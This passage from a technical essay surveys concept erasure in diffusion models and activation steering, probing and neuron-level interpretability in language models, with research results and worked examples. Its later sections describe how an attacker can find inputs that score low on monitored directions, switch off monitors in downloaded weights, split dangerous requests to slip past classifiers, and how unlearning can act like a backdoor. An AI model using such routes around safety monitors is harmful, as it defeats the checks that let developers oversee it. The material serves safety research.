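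With one denoising step, classifiers still detected nudity in 5.8% of pictures, down from 92.6%, and churches in 15.6%, down from 98.4%. Parachutes remained in 54.4%, and the features for parachutes were more numerous and more dispersed than those for nudity. The nudity edit sometimes removed the whole person. Xiahou and colleagues attribute this partly to the edit's strength and partly to the lack of a specified replacement, such as a clothed figure.

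With four denoising steps, UnlearnDiffAtk's prompts produced nudity in 6.0% of attempts, down from 36.6% on the unmodified model, and MMA-Diffusion's did so in 16.6%, down from 42.0%. ConceptPrune, which deletes neurons linked to the concept, did better on both, with rates of 1.4% and 6.3%. The UnlearnDiffAtk prompts transfer poorly between models, as the low rate on the unmodified model suggests, so these results don't show how well the method would resist prompts found by searching on the edited model. They also don't include the picture-based tests that revealed weaknesses in STEREO.

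Erasing two concepts together worked well when their features lay in different blocks. Xiahou and colleagues combined the edited blocks for nudity and Van Gogh without weakening either erasure, although FID rose. Churches and parachutes share a block, so the researchers had to erase them one after the other, and churches then remained in 36% of pictures instead of 20%.

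## What the evidence implies for controlling models through their representations

Language models also turn text into vectors. In activation steering, developers edit those vectors to change a model's behavior, for example to make its replies less toxic. Steering uses the same linear algebra as concept erasure, so some of its limits follow from results about erasure. Other limits depend on how language models store concepts, which only experiments on those models can show.

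### Steering as linear erasure

Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, prove that the usual way to delete a concept by steering is a special case of LEACE, the smallest linear edit that hides a concept from linear predictors. Let h be a vector inside the model, and let C be 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't. The steering vector s is the difference between the class means,

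E[h | C = 1] − E[h | C = 0]

rescaled to length one. Adding a multiple of s to h strengthens the concept, while an orthogonal projection deletes it:

h_new = h − (h · s) s

If every entry in the data has mean 0 and variance 1 and no two entries are correlated, then the whitening matrix in LEACE's formula is the identity and the covariance between h and C points along s. The formula then reduces to this projection.

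Real activations are not standardized, so the projection generally changes the vectors more than LEACE would. It still hides the concept from linear predictors because it makes the class means equal. Like LEACE, it does not protect against nonlinear predictors, such as the later layers of a language model.

Developers may also want to replace one concept with another. Subtracting twice the component along s reflects the vector, which swaps the two sides. For example, if a horse is (1, 0) and a motorcycle is (0, 1), and s points from one to the other, the reflection turns horses into motorcycles but also motorcycles into horses. MidSteer, the method that Gaintseva and colleagues propose, works in one direction only. Let a be the covariance of h with the label for the unwanted concept, and b its covariance with the label for the replacement. For standardized data, the edit is

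h_new = h + (a · h / a · a) (b − a)

Like UCE's edit to the key and value matrices, this replaces however much of the unwanted concept an input contains with a substitute. With a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), it maps horses to motorcycles and leaves motorcycles unchanged. With b = 0, it reduces to the earlier projection.

Gaintseva and colleagues tested these edits on the outputs of the cross-attention layers in Stable Diffusion XL. In the table, LEACE-Switch is the reflection with whitening, the CLIP scores measure how well the pictures match "motorcycle", and FID compares the edited model's pictures with the unedited model's pictures for the same prompts.

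| Edit | CLIP score, horse prompts | CLIP score, motorcycle prompts | FID, motorcycle prompts | FID, cow prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 70.7 | – | – |
| Reflection | 69.5 | 52.9 | 212.4 | 42.7 |
| LEACE-Switch | 68.8 | 53.3 | 207.6 | 25.2 |
| MidSteer | 68.7 | 70.7 | 12.7 | 23.9 |

All three edits replace the horse, but only MidSteer preserves the motorcycle. Whitening reduces the damage to cows, as the theory predicts for data that are not standardized.

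The safety results were less uniform. In Llama-2-7B-chat, Gaintseva and colleagues tried to turn toxicity into helpfulness on prompts likely to provoke toxic text. At five times its normal strength, MidSteer lowered the toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281 and barely affected helpfulness or unrelated concepts. Plain steering, subtracting five times the component along s, left toxicity at 0.380 and reduced the score for unrelated concepts from 8.46 to 3.11 out of 10. In Stable Diffusion XL, the same strength of MidSteer lowered the violence score from 99.6 to 6.0.

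These results support MidSteer as a practical method more than they support the theory. The edit is proven to be the smallest possible only at normal strength, and at five times that strength it no longer satisfies the condition used to derive it. The toxicity score also fell by only a quarter, and Gaintseva and colleagues did not test prompts designed to defeat the edit.

### Information that survives within each class

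LEACE equalizes class means over a whole data set. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* shows that a concept erased this way can remain readable among inputs of the same kind. In its main example, a hospital lets other researchers use vectors computed from chest X-rays to detect a collapsed lung, but wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube, which would reveal past treatment.

Suppose there are 100 images, each represented by a vector with two entries. The first is 10 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 for a tube and 0 otherwise. Tubes are more common among patients with a collapsed lung. LEACE then changes the vectors as follows.

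| Image shows | Number | Before | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung and tube | 40 | (10, 1) | (7, 0.5) |
| Collapsed lung only | 10 | (10, 0) | (13, 0.5) |
| Tube only | 10 | (0, 1) | (−3, 0.5) |
| Neither | 40 | (0, 0) | (3, 0.5) |

The second entry no longer carries any information. The first now averages 5 whether or not an image has a tube, so the tube is linearly guarded. But anyone who knows the diagnosis can tell from the first entry whether there is a tube, because a collapsed lung gives 7 with a tube and 13 without. The first entry originally revealed nothing about the tube beyond what the diagnosis did. LEACE added that information when it lowered the values of images with tubes to equalize the overall means. It also made the diagnosis harder to read, since the gap between the two largest groups shrank from 10 to 4.

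This follows from a general identity. Let q be the share of images with a collapsed lung, and let ρ₁ and ρ₀ be the shares with a tube among images with and without a collapsed lung. After erasure, let μ₁ and μ₀ be the mean vectors of those two classes, and c₁ and c₀ the covariances between vector and tube label within them. If the overall covariance is zero, then

(1 − q) c₀ + q c₁ = −q (1 − q) (ρ₁ − ρ₀) (μ₁ − μ₀)

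For the first entry in the example, the right side is −0.25 × 0.6 × 6.4 = −0.96, and both covariances on the left also equal −0.96. The right side is nonzero whenever the diagnosis and the tube are associated and the vectors still separate the diagnoses on average, so at least one class must retain linear information about the tube.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* tests this on 19,237 real X-rays. It measures how well classifiers detect a tube by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random image with a tube above a random image without one, so 0.5 is chance. Among images with the same diagnosis, classifiers trained on the vectors alone reached 0.870 before erasure with LEACE and still reached 0.771 after it. Nonlinear classifiers account for some of this, but a linear one also reached 0.606. An auditor who looked only at results across all diagnoses might wrongly conclude that the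 vectors disclose nothing extra, because the classifiers reached 0.804 after erasure and the diagnosis alone gives 0.886.

A modified eraser, TC-LEACE, removes the tube's direction within each class instead. In the example, it leaves the first entry unchanged and sets the second to the share of images with that diagnosis that show a tube, 0.8 or 0.2. On the X-rays, a linear classifier's AUROC for the diagnosis fell from 0.907 to 0.731 after LEACE but only to 0.865 after TC-LEACE. Within a diagnosis, nonlinear classifiers could still detect the tube after either method, with an AUROC of 0.767 after TC-LEACE. On 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, LEACE left over 90% of the within-class information for every image encoder.

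The same audit error could occur with language models. A linear probe for a dangerous topic might do no better than chance over all conversations and still work well among conversations about medicine. Even when the topic and the kind of conversation are unrelated, removing one direction can't remove the concept from two kinds of conversation if its direction differs between them, as the direction for sex differed between deer and humans.

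### How well one direction controls a language model

Anthropic's persona vectors, introduced in 2025, are directions for character traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), software can compute one from only a description of the trait. The vector is the difference between the mean activations of two contrasting groups. Developers can subtract it to suppress a trait that fine-tuning has introduced, or monitor the trait by tracking activations along the vector.

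The textbook also describes later work that combines such vectors to control several traits at once. It uses ten vectors, one for each end of the five dimensions in a standard personality model. If each dimension lay exactly along one line, the vector for introversion, for example, would be the vector for extraversion reversed, and five vectors would be enough. Using ten allows for the possibility that suppressing a trait differs from producing its opposite, though it doesn't prove that ten are necessary.

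A larger comparison suggests that how researchers choose a direction matters a great deal. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. Methods had to recognize text that expressed a concept in the detection task, and make the model work the concept into its answers in the steering task. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these three ratings, so it is low if any one of them is low. LoRA, one of the methods in the table, is a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute.

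| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| One direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe detects concepts almost as well as any method but is nearly useless for steering. Choosing the sparse autoencoder feature that best detects a concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score, to 0.157. The gap between detecting and controlling a concept therefore exists in language models as well as image models. A single direction trained for both tasks steers over five times as well as the probe's direction, so the gap doesn't show that a concept needs several directions.

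That trained direction scored close to prompting in the smaller model, but in the larger one it scored 0.40 to 0.63, against about 1.07 for prompting. Stronger steering always made the models worse at following instructions. These experiments test adding a concept to responses to ordinary instructions, so they don't show which method best withstands a user trying to get around it. Wu and colleagues note that jailbreaks, prompts designed to bypass a model's restrictions, can also get around prompting and fine-tuning.

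Sparse autoencoders performed poorly partly because their features were badly labeled. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features to topics using the tags that people had attached to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Features chosen this way steered about as well as LoRA on several of the sites, but less well than prompting. The method normally also checks each feature's effect on the output, but skipping this check made little difference. Features that detected a topic accurately therefore often produced it too, unlike the probes in AxBench.

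Jørgensen and Hansen still describe steering as "controlled damage" to a model and see more use for it in research than in products. Their topics were also simpler than many of AxBench's concepts, and the scores for prompting rose too.

### Directions or neurons

All these methods assume that directions are the right units for understanding and controlling a network. In late 2026, there was a dispute over whether researchers should have been studying individual neurons instead. In a language model, these neurons are in the layers between the attention layers. Each neuron computes one number from its input, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the activations. So each neuron has its own direction and a nonlinear rule for when to add it.

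Researchers had largely given up on interpreting individual neurons because many seemed to mix unrelated concepts. A well-known neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores several unrelated ones in each neuron. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that this was a misreading. It estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that another 7% have two related jobs. Many apparent mixtures arise as a neuron's job grows during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself".

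Cammarata offers this as a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on where one sets the boundaries between concepts. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that other researchers were skeptical. Christopher Potts, a coauthor of AxBench, called the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture.

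*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of one Qwen model raised its prediction loss by just 2.9%. These layers have several groups of neurons, and the model uses only some of the groups for each token. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do have unrelated jobs. An earlier paper, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar conclusion about sparsity, finding that describing a computation takes no more neurons than sparse autoencoder features.

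A small percentage of a model's neurons can still be a large number. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply to Goodfire, where Cammarata works, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 open models. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons required fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but their number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 per token. Even if each neuron had a clear meaning, nobody could check that many by hand.

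Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add rather than what activates them. It found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. This is compatible with the finding in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* that even the neurons most strongly associated with a concept also respond to others, because a neuron can serve different concepts on different occasions. One neuron in Llama 3.1, for instance, adds the name "John" both for a password-cracking program and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so switching it off could affect answers about either.

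The most important result for erasure is that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that these neurons generally represent related concepts, so an investigator can often understand how the model recalls the fact. That makes the routes to the fact easier to find, but someone who wants to remove it still has to find every one, just as removing nudity from an image model requires covering many forms.

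The practical difference between neurons and directions also seems small so far. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that the vectors that neurons add steer a model about as well as trained methods do. Neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples, but they need no labels.

### Where the analogy with image models breaks

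Stable Diffusion 1.4 receives the same prompt embedding at every denoising step, whereas a language model writes one token at a time, and each token joins the input for the next. Small failures can therefore accumulate in a language model. If an edit lets an unwanted word through 0.1% of the time at each step, and the steps are independent, an answer of 1,000 tokens will contain at least one such word 63% of the time, since 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

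In practice the steps are not independent, because a word that the edit fails to suppress can make related words more likely. The model might also describe an erased concept without naming it, and that description would act as a prompt for the rest of the answer. Users can strengthen the effect by asking follow-up questions about what the model wrote. An edit to a language model therefore has to keep the concept suppressed in response to the model's own text as well as the user's.

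Image models also have some feedback, because the denoiser receives its own unfinished picture at each step. If an unedited model begins a picture and the edited model finishes it, an erased object often returns. Models that generate pictures token by token are even more like language models. But image generation ends after a fixed number of steps, while a conversation can continue for as long as the user wants.

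Harm is also harder to measure in text than in images. Gaintseva and colleagues used CLIP to score every concept in images, including violence. For text, they needed a toxicity classifier, a separate model for helpfulness, and a language model to judge other concepts. They also had to change the toxicity prompts, because the chat models often refused to answer the standard ones. A low toxicity score on the standard prompts would have been weak evidence that steering worked, since the models' existing training would have produced it anyway.

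Automated judges make mistakes even with simple topics. Jørgensen and Hansen found answers that clearly contained the requested topic but received a concept score of zero. Dangerous instructions are harder to judge, because the judge may have to determine whether they would work. A user can also divide a dangerous request into questions with harmless answers, so that no single answer contains what a classifier is meant to detect. Nudity has disputed boundaries, but a classifier can at least process the whole image. Without a reliable measure of harm, it is hard to choose a direction to remove or to tell whether removing it worked.

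### Editing representations or filtering the training data

Controlling models through their representations has several advantages. MidSteer needs only 1,000 examples of each concept and 50,000 general ones to compute its edit. The edit can be merged into the model's weights, so it adds no computation when the model runs. Developers can inspect a direction by seeing which inputs score highly on it and what happens when they add it to the model's representations. In image models, removing a few directions eliminated most nudity from images generated with ordinary prompts. In a language model, steering can reduce toxicity without much damage to other abilities.

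Monitoring is probably a better use of these directions than erasing concepts. If a model stores a concept in several places, reading one of them is enough to detect it, but erasing it requires clearing them all. Monitoring also leaves the activations unchanged, so a false alarm can damage the answer only if the developer acts on it. Simple directions worked better for detection than for control in AxBench and in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4.

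Both uses are weaker against someone trying to defeat them. An attacker who knows the monitored directions can search for an input that scores low on them but still produces the concept, as the attacks on AEIOU showed. A company that runs the model on its own servers can retrain the monitor on successful attacks, but someone who has downloaded the weights can switch the monitor off.

Retraining a language model to forget something may not remove it either. Shone and Dunlap examined public models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and some seemed to work like a backdoor, a mechanism that changes the model's behavior only for a particular kind of input. This resembles avoidance in image models, where the denoiser can still draw a concept but the prompt no longer leads to it.

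Filtering the training data removes unwanted material before the model can learn from it. This should make the model more robust, mainly because an attacker can't recover knowledge the model never acquired. Researchers can test this by fine-tuning on a limited amount of the unwanted material and measuring how quickly the ability returns. A model whose knowledge is only blocked may need just enough training to undo the block, while a filtered model has to learn the content itself. There is some evidence for this difference in image models, where CCE, the attack that learns an unconstrained vector, was much less successful at producing concepts absent from the training data than concepts a developer had erased.

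However, filtering can't guarantee that a model won't learn an unwanted concept. Suppose 1% of a billion captioned pictures show the concept and a filter catches 99% of them. The remaining 100,000 examples may be enough to learn from. A model might also assemble the concept from permitted material, such as medical drawings and pictures of swimwear. Someone who has the weights can supply the missing examples through fine-tuning, and a user of a language model can put missing information in the prompt.

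Mistakes in filtering are also much harder to correct. A developer who finds that a direction removes too much can easily compute a new one, but may have to retrain the model if a filter removed too much. Filtering also suits some concepts better than others. A model can do without detailed instructions for a dangerous procedure, but one trained without toxic language may be bad at recognizing it, and a medical image model needs pictures of unclothed bodies. In the last two cases, the developer wants the model to learn the concept but use it only in some contexts, and neither filtering nor a fixed projection can do that.
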